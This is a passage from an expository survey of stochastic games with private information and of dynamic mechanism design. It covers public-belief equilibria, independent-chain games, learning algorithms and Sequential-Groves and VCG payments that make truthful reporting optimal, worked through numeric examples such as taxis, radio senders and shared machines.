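When everyone sees all actions and local states change independently, the agents can share one belief about each agent. Carla learns nothing about Dan's orders from her own, so any third party who has watched the bidding has the same belief about Dan as she does. Dan can work out this belief too. In the example of ten cabs with a hundred positions each, ten separate beliefs need 1,000 probabilities instead of the 10^20 needed for a joint belief. However, this requires every driver to see all the others' actions, which the drivers in the original example do not.

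Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, use shared information to turn a game with hidden states into one without them. They replace each agent with an imaginary player who knows only what is public. This player chooses a prescription, which assigns an action to each private state, such as "bid if High, do not bid if Low". The real agent then takes the action prescribed for its private state. Since the imaginary players all have the same information, the usual definition of Markov perfect equilibrium applies to them, with the public belief as the state.

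Nayyar and colleagues assume that beliefs do not depend on strategies. This holds, for example, if everything agents see becomes public one period later. If Dan's orders always became public a week later, Carla's belief about the current week would be either 0.9 or 0.1, whatever his bidding strategy. One can then work backwards from the last period, as in a game with a visible state, by solving a one-period game for every possible belief.

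#### Why the calculation becomes circular

If beliefs depend on strategies, one cannot calculate next period's belief without knowing this period's prescriptions. But the best prescriptions depend on how the others will interpret each action. Ouyang and colleagues and Vasal and colleagues handle this by solving for both at once in each period. Let θ_i(s_i) be the action that agent i's prescription assigns to state s_i, and let F(b, θ, a) be the belief that follows from b when the agents expect the prescriptions θ and see the actions a. For each agent and each of its possible states, θ_i(s_i) must be an action a_i that maximizes

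E[ r_i(s, a) + γ V_i(F(b, θ, a), s_i′) ].

The expectation is taken over the other agents' states and actions and agent i's next state. The prescriptions θ are the solution, but F also depends on them, so this is a fixed-point problem. When agent i considers a different action, F still uses the original θ, because the others do not know that i has changed its plan.

Dan's bidding with the original costs, 0.2 and 0.6, illustrates this. Suppose Carla expects him to bid only if his orders are High, so she buys only after a bid. Dan would then gain 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by bidding with Low orders, so this prescription is not a solution. It would be one if bidding with Low orders cost him 1.2. "Never bid" is also a solution, because Carla buys without seeing a bid and Dan has no reason to pay for one.

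The full method's backward pass finds prescriptions for every possible belief in every period. Its forward pass starts from the initial belief, applies the prescriptions and updates the belief after each action. Vasal and colleagues prove that the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even when agents may deviate to strategies that use their whole history. They also prove that the method can find every equilibrium in which strategies depend only on private states and public beliefs.

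#### A worked case

In Vasal and colleagues' example, two players can each contribute to a shared project in two periods. Both gain 1 in any period when at least one contributes. A player's cost of contributing is 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 1.2 with probability 0.1. It is the same in both periods, and only that player knows it.

In one equilibrium, player 1 never contributes in the first period, while player 2 contributes if their cost is low. Player 2's action therefore reveals their cost. In the second period, high-cost players never contribute, and low-cost players do so with these probabilities.

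| Player 2 in the first period | Belief that player 2's cost is high | Low-cost player 1 contributes | Low-cost player 2 contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Did not contribute | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A low-cost player 1 behaves differently in the two rows although their own cost is the same. In either row, the second period is worth 0.8 to them. If they wait in the first period, player 2 contributes with probability 0.9, so they expect a total of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Contributing would give them 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A low-cost player 2 gets 1.6 by contributing. If they held back, player 1 would conclude that player 2's cost was high, and player 2 would get nothing in the first period and 0.9 in the second.

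This equilibrium also depends on what player 2 would believe if player 1 contributed in the first period. Player 1 never does so in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine that off-path belief. Under Vasal and colleagues' rule, player 2 would still assign probability 0.1 to player 1 having a high cost. If player 2 instead took the contribution as proof of a high cost, a low-cost player 2 would contribute for certain in the second period. A low-cost player 1 could then get 1.78 by contributing in the first, and the equilibrium would fail. Taking a contribution as proof of a high cost seems implausible, but it is consistent with Bayes' rule.

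Vasal and colleagues also solved a version that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.95. Low-cost players sometimes don't contribute, to make the other player think their cost is high, but players still learn each other's costs within a few periods from almost any initial beliefs. A low-cost player gets between 0.865 and 0.894 per period. Two low-cost players would each get 0.9 if they coordinated perfectly, and at most 0.81 if they contributed independently at random.

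#### Whether such equilibria exist

Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but not necessarily one in which strategies depend only on private states and public beliefs. The usual existence proofs require payoffs to change continuously with strategies, but payoffs can jump when strategies are restricted in this way.

Ouyang and colleagues give an example with two senders who share a communication channel. Each may have a data packet to send, and if both transmit at once, neither packet gets through. Suppose it is the last period, sender 1 has a packet, and sender 2 has one with probability 1/2. If the public belief that sender 1 has a packet is just below 2/3, each sender transmits if it has a packet, and sender 1's expected payoff is 0. If the belief is 2/3 or more, sender 2 does not transmit, and sender 1's payoff is 1. A tiny change in earlier behaviour can move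 the belief across this threshold.

Ouyang and colleagues prove that the equilibrium described here exists in games where agents' private information affects only the others' payoffs and nobody's actions affect how the states change. They conjecture that it exists throughout their model. Vasal and colleagues give conditions that one can check case by case. Their two-period example has such an equilibrium, but its first period does not meet the conditions.

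### A game in which deviations end play

Off-path beliefs are not a problem if nobody has to act after seeing a deviation. De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski (2026) analyse such a game in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight*. Two players watch a number X move at random between 0 and 1 until it reaches either end. Either player can stop the game earlier. Player 1 then pays player 2 an amount that is larger when X is higher, and each player would rather the other stopped first. Only player 1 knows which end X will reach.

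If player 1's behaviour revealed nothing, player 2's belief that X will end at 1 would simply equal X. In equilibrium, player 1 never stops if X is going to end at 0. If it is going to end at 1, player 1 sometimes stops when X reaches a new high. Each new high at which player 1 does not stop therefore makes player 2 think an end at 1 less likely. Suppose X is 0.5 and player 1 would already have stopped with probability 0.4 if X were going to end at 1. Player 2's belief is then

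0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

The lower belief makes player 2 more willing to stop, which is what player 1 wants. But continuing lowers that belief only because player 1 sometimes stops.

The state consists of X and player 2's belief. The only deviation player 2 can see is an unexpected stop, which ends the game, so player 2 can keep using Bayes' rule with player 1's equilibrium strategy as long as the game continues. De Angelis and colleagues require optimal play from every combination of X and belief that can arise, and they do not need a rule for updating beliefs after an unexpected action.

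### When there is no shared belief

The public belief works as a state because Dan can calculate what Carla believes about him. If she had only heard rumours about his bids, Dan would need a belief about what she had heard. To predict his behaviour, Carla would need a belief about his belief, and so on without end.

*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) studies two opponents who each receive private, noisy measurements of a common state. The paper assumes that each player takes the other's estimate of the state to be the same as their own. Its algorithm alternates between working forwards to find the estimates for given strategies and working backwards to find the strategies for given estimates. The equilibrium it finds is only approximate, because a fully rational player would keep reasoning about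 what the other believes.

Tavafoghi and colleagues allow hidden actions and noisy private observations without this shortcut. Agents discard private information that does not matter for future decisions and share a public belief about the rest. The approach relies on the condition that if one agent can detect a deviation, all the others can detect it at the same time from public information.

The taxi drivers that Cavallo and colleagues describe start with little public information. To predict what another driver will report, a driver would have to guess what that driver has inferred from fares no one else has seen.

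## When an agent's own state is enough

In some games an agent doesn't need to guess the other agents' states. This can be because those states matter but nothing the agent observes carries any information about them, because there are so many other agents that their average state hardly varies, or because the best action is the same whatever the others' states are.

### Players who meet only in their rewards

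Suppose two senders share a radio channel. Each sender's queue is either empty or holds one packet. An empty queue receives a packet with probability 0.5 per period. A sender with a packet can wait, which keeps the packet, or send, which empties the queue. Sending always subtracts 0.7 from the sender's payoff, and it adds 1 if the other sender is silent. If both send at once, both packets are lost. Each sender's choices therefore affect the other's payoff but not the other's queue.

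This is a game with independent chains. In 2007, Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues proved in *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* that such games have equilibria in which each player looks only at its own current state. Their players remember their own past states and actions, observe nothing about the others, and care about their long-run average payoff per period. A sender's record of its own queue gives it no information about the other queue, so memory doesn't help.

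*Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022) sets out the problem each player has to solve. Its main tool is the occupancy measure ρ_i(s_i, a_i), the long-run share of periods in which player i is in state s_i and takes action a_i. It satisfies ρ_i(s_i, a_i) = ν_i(s_i) σ_i(a_i | s_i), where ν_i(s_i) is the long-run share of periods in state s_i and σ_i(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the player's strategy picks a_i in that state.

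1. The chains are independent and each strategy uses only its own player's state. The probability of a joint state s at date t is therefore the product of the probabilities of the local states s_j.
2. In joint state s, the players choose independently, so the probability of the joint action a is the product of the σ_j(a_j | s_j).
3. As t grows, the probability of each local state s_j approaches ν_j(s_j). The long-run frequency of s and a together is therefore the product of the ρ_j(s_j, a_j).

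Player i's average payoff is

V_i = Σ_s,a r_i(s, a) Π_j ρ_j(s_j, a_j) = Σ_s_i,a_i ρ_i(s_i, a_i) v_i(s_i, a_i),

where

v_i(s_i, a_i) = Σ_s_−i,a_−i r_i(s, a) Π_j≠i ρ_j(s_j, a_j)

is the average reward for taking a_i in s_i, given how often the other players are in each of their states and take each of their actions. As long as the others keep their strategies, v_i is a fixed reward that depends only on player i's own state and action. Player i therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal strategy that uses only the current local state.

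Step 3 requires each chain's state probabilities to converge over time. If two cabs each alternate strictly between the station and the harbour, each is at the station half the time. The product formula implies that both are there a quarter of the time, but they are there together either half the time or never, depending on where they started. Etesami rules this out by assuming that the influence of every chain's starting state fades at some minimum rate.

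### Choosing frequencies instead of actions

Player i can solve its problem by choosing the frequencies ρ_i directly. They must be non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy a balance condition for each state s_i′:

Σ_s_i,a_i ρ_i(s_i, a_i) τ_i(s_i, a_i, s_i′) = Σ_a_i ρ_i(s_i′, a_i).

The left side is how often the player enters the state, and the right side is how often the player is in it. The payoff and the conditions are linear in ρ_i, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The probability of taking a_i in s_i is then ρ_i(s_i, a_i) divided by the total frequency of s_i.

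For the senders, the balance condition means that packets must leave the queue as often as they arrive. A sender that sends whenever it can has an empty queue two thirds of the time and sends in one third of all periods. By waiting more often, it can choose any lower frequency x_i. If the other sender sends with frequency x_j, each packet gets through with probability 1 − x_j, so the average payoff is

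x_i(1 − x_j − 0.7) = x_i(0.3 − x_j).

The endless game reduces to a one-shot game in which each sender chooses the fraction of the time it transmits, between 0 and 1/3. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one sender transmits whenever it can and the other stays silent. In the third, both choose 0.3. Each queue then holds a packet 40% of the time, so each sender transmits a waiting packet with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

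Etesami uses this one-shot game to prove that a stationary equilibrium always exists. Each player's payoff is linear in its own frequencies, and a theorem by Rosen guarantees an equilibrium in games of this kind. Altman and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem instead. They also allow constraints, such as a cap on a sender's average power, provided that each player can satisfy its own constraints with some slack, whatever the other players do.

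### Why the date can matter

Discounting creates a problem that does not show up in long-run averages. Suppose Carla, from the workshop example, can pay 0.7 each week for a contract that pays 1 if Dan's orders are High that week. She knows they are High in week 0, and as before, they stay the same from one week to the next with probability 0.9. She no longer sees his bids or learns which contracts have paid.

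If Dan's orders are High with probability p this week, they are High next week with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). The distance between this probability and 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each week, so if orders are High in week 0, the probability that they are High in week t is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^t.

| Week | Probability that Dan's orders are High | Carla's expected gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
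| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.664 | −0.036 |

Carla should buy up to week 4 and then stop. At a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth 0.62, compared with −0.21 for buying every week and 0 for never buying. If her own state never changes, no strategy that ignores the date can earn more than 0. Her own state is not enough for choosing the best action, even though her chain and Dan's are independent and she learns nothing about him.

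However, she needs only her own state and the date, not the whole history, because the starting state and Dan's strategy determine the probability of High orders at every date. If she cares only about her long-run average, she can ignore the date as well. Never buying is then optimal, because the gains from the first five weeks do not affect that average.

The date is also irrelevant if Dan's chain starts in its long-run distribution. If his orders are High with probability 0.5 in week 0, they are High with probability 0.5 in every later week, and Carla should never buy. When all chains start this way and no player observes anything about the others, each player's belief about the others never changes. Each player then has a stationary best reply that uses only its own state and is optimal after every private history, even with discounting. If all players use such strategies, all three clauses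 of Cavallo and colleagues' definition hold.

The starting distribution has to fit the strategies, though. The senders' equilibrium with frequencies of 0.3 requires each queue to have a 0.4 probability of starting with a packet. If the queues start empty, the channel is free in the first period but busier than usual in the second, because an empty queue holds a packet one period later with probability 0.5 rather than 0.4.

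### What payoffs reveal

Carla's case would also change if she learned each week whether her contract had paid. After a payment, she would know that Dan's orders had been High, so they would be High the next week with probability 0.9 and she should buy again. Altman and colleagues exclude this by assuming that strategies do not depend on realized payoffs, because a player could use those payoffs to estimate the other players' states and actions.

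The assumption matters for the senders too. Suppose both use the equilibrium with sending frequencies of 0.3, and sender 1 can see whether its packets get through. After a collision, sender 2's queue is empty in the next period. In the period after that, sender 2 has a packet with probability 0.5, so it sends with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If sender 1's packet got through instead, sender 2 sends in that period with probability 0.268. Sender 1 is indifferent between sending and waiting when this probability is 0.3. If it has a new packet two periods after its last attempt, it should wait if that attempt failed and send if it succeeded.

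Etesami's players do see their payoffs, but the definition of equilibrium compares a stationary strategy only with other stationary strategies. The senders' strategies pass that comparison but fail clause (a), which also allows deviations that use memory.

The taxi drivers are in a similar situation. Given the action, a cab's next position depends only on its current position, so the cabs' chains are formally independent. But the dispatcher chooses the actions using everyone's reports. A driver who reports being near the station and still gets no fare there learns something about the other cabs, and where that driver goes next depends on what the others have reported.

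### States that a long-run average ignores

A one-time cost also has no effect on a long-run average. Suppose sender 1 starts with a faulty antenna, which it can repair properly at a cost of 1 or carelessly at a cost of 100. Either repair works, and the fault never returns. Both costs average to zero over infinitely many periods, so the careless repair can be part of an equilibrium. In Altman and colleagues' construction, a player may take any action in a state whose long-run frequency is zero.

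With discounting, the careless repair would reduce the sender's payoff by 99 if the fault is there at the start. So an equilibrium for long-run averages can include choices that clause (a) would rule out under discounting.

### Many players

Carla could predict quite accurately what share of 10,000 workshops have High orders, even though she cannot tell whether one workshop's orders are High. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) used this idea in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*. In their "oblivious equilibrium", each firm looks only at its own state and acts as if the rest of the industry were always at its long-run average. They proved that this approximates a Markov perfect equilibrium more and more closely as the market grows, provided that a few large firms do not dominate it.

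The error depends on the number of firms. For example, suppose a firm has n competitors whose states are independent, and each is High half the time.

1. The share of competitors that are High has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). This is 5 percentage points for n = 100 and half a point for n = 10,000.
2. Suppose a change of x in this share changes the firm's payoff in that period by at most Lx. A firm that assumes the share is always 1/2 then misjudges the value of any plan by at most L/(2√n) per period on average.
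3. At worst, the firm overrates the plan it chooses by this much and underrates the best plan by as much. Knowing the true share in every period would therefore gain it at most L/√n per period, or L/((1 − γ)√n) in total.

With L = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1 for 100 competitors and 0.1 for 10,000. It assumes that the competitors start in their long-run distribution, that their states fluctuate independently, and that one firm's actions do not affect the others' states. A recession that hits all firms at once does not average out, so firms would need to include it in the state.

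The error can shrink much faster. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) studies traders who try to profit from changes to a stock index. When an index adds a company, funds that copy the index have to buy its shares, so other traders buy them in advance. In the version with very many small traders, each follows a schedule that depends only on the date, the trader's own forecast and the public announcement of the new index members.

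If these traders start with no shares and no earlier trades are still affecting prices, none of them can gain more than an amount of order ε² by deviating, where ε is 1/n plus the gap between the average forecast of the n traders and the average that the schedules assume. If there is no such gap, having ten times as many traders reduces the bound by a factor of 100. The bound depends on the square of ε because trading costs are quadratic, so a small error in the size of a trade costs only about the square of that error. Fiechtner and Blanchet point out that the schedules need not be optimal in every later situation, for example after a trader has ended up with far too many shares.

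### When hidden facts do not change the best action

Fiechtner and Blanchet find strategies for a fixed number of traders that are exactly optimal in every situation. Each trader sees their own holdings, the average holdings and the effect of past trades on prices, but not any other trader's holdings.

This is enough because a trader cares only about how much the others trade in total. In equilibrium, each trader's rate of buying or selling is a linear function of what that trader sees, with the same coefficients on holdings for everyone. As a simplified example, suppose every trader sells 10% of their holdings each day. Two traders who hold 400 shares between them then sell 40, whether they hold 200 each or 100 and 300. If each instead sold 10% of only the shares they held above 250, the two would sell nothing in the first case and 5 in the second, so a third trader would need a belief about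 how the shares were divided between them.

The best trade is therefore the same for every division of the others' holdings that fits what the trader sees. The equilibrium still holds if everyone's holdings become public, but it requires traders to know the average holdings, which nobody publishes. Fiechtner and Blanchet suggest estimating them from records of market orders, but they call their procedure crude.

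*Private Markovian Equilibrium in Stackelberg Markov Games for Smart Grid Demand Response* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2025) analyses a game in which electricity users do not know how much power the others have stored. A private Markovian strategy depends on the date, the publicly known supply of renewable power and the user's own storage level. Such strategies form a private Markovian equilibrium if no user can gain by switching to another one. On its own, this condition is weaker than clause (a), because it does not consider deviations that use memory and it compares payoffs only from the start of the game.

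In Huang and colleagues' main model, however, how much electricity the other users have stored does not matter. Suppose two users value each unit of electricity at 7, and the price per unit is 1 plus the total number of units they buy. If they buy d_1 and d_2 units, user 1's net benefit is d_1(6 − d_1 − d_2), and in equilibrium both buy 2. A user with a charged battery still values another unit at 7, so the battery does not affect how much the user buys. Users also have no reason to save electricity, since a unit is worth the same whenever it is consumed. In the equilibrium that Huang and colleagues construct, users immediately consume everything they have bought or stored.

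The other users' purchases depend only on the date and the public supply of renewable power. A user therefore gains nothing from knowing their storage levels or the history of the game, and so can't do better by deviating to a strategy that uses memory. This result depends on the value of a unit being constant. If each additional unit were worth less than the one before, a user with a full battery would buy less, and knowing how full other users' batteries were would help predict the price.

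This structure also makes the equilibrium easy to compute. A single function, called a potential, changes by exactly as much as a user's payoff whenever that user alone changes its purchases. At each step, the user with the most to gain adjusts its purchases, which raises the potential, until no user can gain any more. Huang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, and they simulate up to 50 users.

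### Finding an equilibrium

Equilibria can be hard to find even when the players' chains are independent. Each player's own problem is manageable, since a driver whose cab has a hundred possible positions needs one frequency for each position and action instead of a plan for every joint state. But the players' frequencies must also be best replies to one another. Ordinary one-shot games are the special case in which every player has only one state, so Etesami concludes that finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general.

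*A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012) combines the players' linear programs into a single optimization problem whose global minima correspond exactly to the stationary equilibria. With two players whose constraints do not depend on each other's strategies, the function to minimize is quadratic. It may have many local minima, though, and an algorithm that stops at one that is not global has not found an equilibrium.

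### Learning from local observations

Players can also try to learn good strategies while they play. Etesami's 2022 algorithm assumes that players know their own transition probabilities. It divides play into episodes, each of which ends once every player has visited all of its states, and strategies stay fixed within an episode. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) drops the assumption about transition probabilities but keeps the episodes, so players still need a signal that an episode has ended.

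*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, October 2026) removed the episodes and the signal as well. Each player sees only its own states, actions and payoffs, and does the following in every period.

1. It chooses an action using its current estimate of its best frequencies.
2. It divides the payoff it receives by the estimated frequency of the state and action that produced it. This corrects for the fact that the player tries some actions much less often than others.
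3. It records which state came next. Whenever its count for some state and action reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two, it narrows the range of transition probabilities that it considers plausible.
4. It shifts its frequencies towards what has paid well, while keeping them consistent with the plausible transition probabilities and above a small minimum δ, so that it never stops exploring.

Etesami measures success by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per period by using the best stationary strategy against what the others actually did. If all players use the algorithm for T periods, with high probability each player's regret is at most of order 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors and a small loss due to the minimum δ. The bound depends on the sizes of the local state spaces, not on the number of joint states, which makes the method suitable for games with many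 players.

But the constants are large. The theorem requires T to be at least 256S³AH⁴/δ⁴, where S and A are the largest numbers of local states and actions any player has, and H is the longest expected time a player needs to visit all of its states. With two states, two actions, H = 2 and δ = 0.05, this is about ten billion periods. The algorithm may work well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

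Low regret gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy, but this may not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, the two senders could take turns, each using the channel whenever it can for half the time and staying silent for the other half. Each would earn 0.05 per period on average. The best fixed strategy against the other's behaviour would earn 0.044, so neither has any regret. But if each sender used its average frequency of 1/6 throughout, each would earn 0.022 and could double this by sending twice as often.

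Etesami proves that the strategies themselves converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium under a further condition called variational stability. This condition requires the game to have a single equilibrium, and the directions in which the players could raise their payoffs must on balance point towards it from any other combination of frequencies. The senders' game has three equilibria, so it does not meet the condition. Where the condition holds, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in the resulting equilibrium players again compare their strategies only with other stationary strategies.

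## Payments that make honesty optimal whatever the others' states and models

In the electricity game, users could ignore one another's storage levels because every unit of electricity had the same value to them. A planner can produce a similar effect in many other games by making payments. In the scheme of Cavallo and colleagues, the planner pays each agent what all the others earn. The idea comes from Theodore Groves, who proposed such payments in 1973 for decisions that a group makes only once.

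Their scheme is called Sequential-Groves. The planner first works out the policy π*, which gives the highest total expected reward from every joint state. Then, in every period:

1. Each agent i reports a local state ŝ_i, which may be false.
2. The planner carries out the joint action a = π*(ŝ).
3. The planner pays each agent i the transfer T_i(ŝ) = Σ_j≠i r_j(ŝ_j, a_j), which is the sum of the other agents' rewards according to their reports.

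Agents value a unit of money as much as a unit of reward. In the first taxi example, driver A could earn 19 from the client at the station and driver B only 15. If both are honest, A gets the job and the planner pays B 19, the amount A earns. If B lies and gets the job, B earns 15 and the planner pays B nothing because A is idle. B therefore loses 4 by lying, the same amount the company loses.

### Two jobs on one machine

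Suppose Eva and Finn share a machine that can do one job per period. Each has one job, and only the owner knows its value. Eva's is worth 5 to her and Finn's is worth 3 to him. A job keeps its value while it waits, but the discount factor is 0.9. This is a small case of the scheduling problem that *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) uses to introduce its payments.

The planner should do the more valuable job first. If both owners are honest, Eva's job goes first and the total value is 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7. Finn could reverse the order by claiming that his job is worth 6.

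| Finn's report | Finn's own reward | Payments to Finn | Finn's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 2.7 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 6 (false) | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Finn would gain 0.3 by lying if there were no payments, but with them he loses 0.2. Eva also does worse by lying, since she gets 7.7 if both are honest and 7.5 if she makes her job look less valuable than Finn's.

Finn does not need to know what Eva's job is worth. If it is worth v, he gets 3 + 0.9v when his job goes first and v + 2.7 when hers goes first.

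| Value of Eva's job | Finn's total if his job goes first | Finn's total if hers goes first | Order if both are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | Finn first |
| 2.5 | 5.25 | 5.2 | Finn first |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Either |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.7 | Eva first |
| 10 | 12 | 12.7 | Eva first |

Finn gains 0.3 − 0.1v by going first, which is positive only if v is below 3. An honest report gives him the better order in every row. Claiming 6 changes the order only if v is between 3 and 6, and claiming 2 changes it only if v is between 2 and 3. Either change makes him worse off.

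If the planner instead sold the first slot to the higher bidder for the amount of the bid, Finn would have to guess Eva's bid. The slot is worth 0.3 to him, and he would want to bid just enough to beat her.

### The proof

Cavallo and colleagues' first theorem is that if all agents have the same discount factor, truthful reporting is a Markov perfect equilibrium under Sequential-Groves. To prove it, take any agent i and suppose all the others report truthfully from now on. Let s be the true joint state, and let V*(s) be the total expected discounted reward of all agents when the planner follows π* from s.

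1. In each period, agent i earns r_i(s_i, a_i) and receives Σ_j≠i r_j(ŝ_j, a_j). The others are truthful, so ŝ_j = s_j for each of them. Agent i's income is therefore Σ_j r_j(s_j, a_j), the total reward of the whole system. This is true even if agent i lies, because its report affects its income only through the action a.
2. If agent i is truthful too, the planner applies π* to the true joint state in every period. Agent i's expected payoff is then V*(s).
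3. Suppose agent i lies once and is truthful from then on. The planner takes some action a′, and agent i's expected payoff is Σ_j r_j(s_j, a′_j) + γ Σ_s′ τ(s, a′, s′) V*(s′), where τ(s, a′, s′) is the probability that the next joint state is s′.
4. Because π* is optimal, V*(s) is the highest value that this expression can take for any feasible joint action. The lie therefore gives agent i at most V*(s).
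5. This holds in every joint state, including those that result from earlier lies. No single lie ever helps, so by the one-deviation principle no series of lies helps either.

Since the agents are truthful, the planner always acts on the true joint state and achieves the best possible total. No agent loses by taking part, because rewards and payments are never negative.

A companion paper, *Optimal Coordination of Loosely-Coupled Self-Interested Robots* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006), gives a shorter version of the argument. Agent i wants the planner to maximize the system's total reward, which the planner is already trying to do, and a lie only gives the planner worse information.

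### Why beliefs drop out

Agent i does not know the other agents' states s_−i or the set of local models M. Let b(s_−i, M) be the probability it gives to each possibility, and let L(s, M) be its payoff from a given lie. The expected advantage of honesty is

Σ b(s_−i, M) [V*_M(s) − L(s, M)],

where the sum runs over all possible states and models of the others. By step 4, no term in brackets is negative, so the sum cannot be negative for any belief b.

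This is why Cavallo and colleagues remark that the Bayesian updating in clause (b) becomes irrelevant. An agent who updates badly, or not at all, still does best by being honest. There is also no need to decide what agents should believe after a surprise, which determined whether Dan's bidding was an equilibrium. The driver who has just lost two station fares may well have learned where another cab is, but can no longer profit from a false report. Truthful reporting uses only an agent's own state, so it satisfies clause (c), and the proof establishes clause (a).

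Bergemann and Välimäki say these payments guarantee "interim" incentive compatibility, meaning that honesty is a best reply after every history if the others are honest. The proof establishes the stronger periodic ex post property, because it compares payoffs separately in each joint state before averaging over any of them.

### What honesty does and does not depend on

Honesty is optimal whatever has happened before. The planner's actions and payments depend only on current reports, so a past lie affects them only through the joint state it led to. If a driver's lie yesterday sent the wrong cab across town, the cabs may now be badly placed, but honesty is still the best reply.

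Honesty is also optimal whatever the others' current states are. Finn would still be honest if he saw what Eva's job was worth. He needs to know that the planner has the right model, but he doesn't need to know Eva's local model, which includes the chance that her job will lose value while it waits.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey by Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), points out that paying every agent the entire surplus also works when the agents' private information, here their states, is correlated. Finn may then be able to infer something about Eva's state from his own, but he has no use for it.

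The guarantee does not cover events that have yet to happen. Suppose Eva's job is worth 8 or 0, with equal probability, and nobody can tell which until the machine has done it. Doing her job first gives an expected total of 4 + 2.7 = 6.7, compared with 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 for doing Finn's first. If her job turns out to be worth 0, the total is only 2.7, and Eva will wish she had lied to let Finn go first, which would have given 3. Bergemann and Välimäki use the word "periodic" because later information can cause such regret.

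The proof also relies on four assumptions.

- The other agents are truthful from now on. Otherwise, the payments in step 1 need not equal their actual rewards.
- The planner's models are correct. Suppose Finn's job becomes worthless if it waits, but the planner thinks it keeps its value. If Finn is honest, Eva goes first and he gets only 5. If he claims 6, he gets 3 + 4.5 = 7.5. The lie corrects the planner's mistake.
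- Values are private, so that no agent's reward depends on another agent's local state. If the gold that Eva will find depends on what Finn has seen upstream, the planner has to use Finn's report to calculate her reward. Finn could then report rich deposits and collect payments for gold that Eva never finds. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, likewise begin with private values.
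- The agents have the same discount factor. Suppose the planner can obtain a total of 4 now or 5 next period. At a discount factor of 0.9, it should wait, because 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the later total at only 2.5, so it would lie to get the 4 now.

### Why honesty is not a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if it is a best reply whatever the others do. In a one-off decision, Groves payments make honesty dominant. Under these payments, Finn's payoff is the true value of the outcome to him plus its value to Eva according to her report. If he is honest, the planner maximizes this sum, whether or not Eva tells the truth.

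Over several periods, this no longer works. Suppose Eva's job is worth 5, but she reports 3.5 in the first period. If her job has to wait, she reports the true value in the second.

- If Finn honestly reports 3, Eva's job goes first. He receives 3.5 and then earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, a total of 6.2.
- If he claims 4, his job goes first. He earns 3 and then receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, a total of 7.5.

Finn gains 1.3 by lying because his first report determines whether Eva makes a second one. The planner expects her job to count for 3.5 whenever it is done, but it counts for 5 if she gets to report again. A planner who knows that values never change could notice the inconsistency. If values can change while a job waits, Eva's second report is not suspicious.

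*Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) describes the same problem in general terms. Another agent may lie today to bring about a better state tomorrow, and then report truthfully. The paper conjectures that when chance affects how agents' states change, no scheme can both make honesty dominant and always maximize the total, even if everyone knows all the models.

The problem disappears if nothing is random and agents make all their reports at the start. *The Strategic LQG System* (2018) proves that honesty is dominant when each agent announces its utility function, its initial state and the rule by which its state changes, and the planner then fixes the whole plan. The planner decides only once, even though the plan takes many periods to carry out. Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey that when private information changes over time, efficient schemes do not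 in general have dominant strategies.

### Charging the agents

Sequential-Groves is very expensive because the planner pays each agent the sum of the others' rewards. With n agents, the expected cost is (n − 1)V*. For ten taxi drivers, this is nine times the company's total profit. In the companion paper's example, prospectors' robots search a riverbed for gold, and the planner would have to pay out roughly n times the value of all the gold.

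The planner can recover the money by charging each agent an amount that the agent cannot influence. Such a charge lowers the payoff from honesty and from every lie by the same amount, so honesty remains optimal. In a one-off decision, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each agent what the others could have obtained without that agent. Over many periods, keeping the charge outside the agent's control is harder because an agent's reports today affect the others' later states.

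Cavallo and colleagues therefore calculate the charge before anyone reports anything. In their Sequential-VCG mechanism, the transfer is

T_i(ŝ) = Σ_j≠i r_j(ŝ_j, a_j) − (1 − γ) V*_−i(s⁰).

Here s⁰ is the joint state at the start, which the planner knows, and V*_−i(s⁰) is the other agents' expected total earnings under π*. Agent i is present in this calculation, unlike in the standard VCG charge. The agent pays the same amount every period, and the factor 1 − γ makes the charges' total present value V*_−i(s⁰). If everyone is honest, the charges cancel the payments on average, so each agent can expect to keep what it earns and the planner can expect to break even.

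#### Two robots
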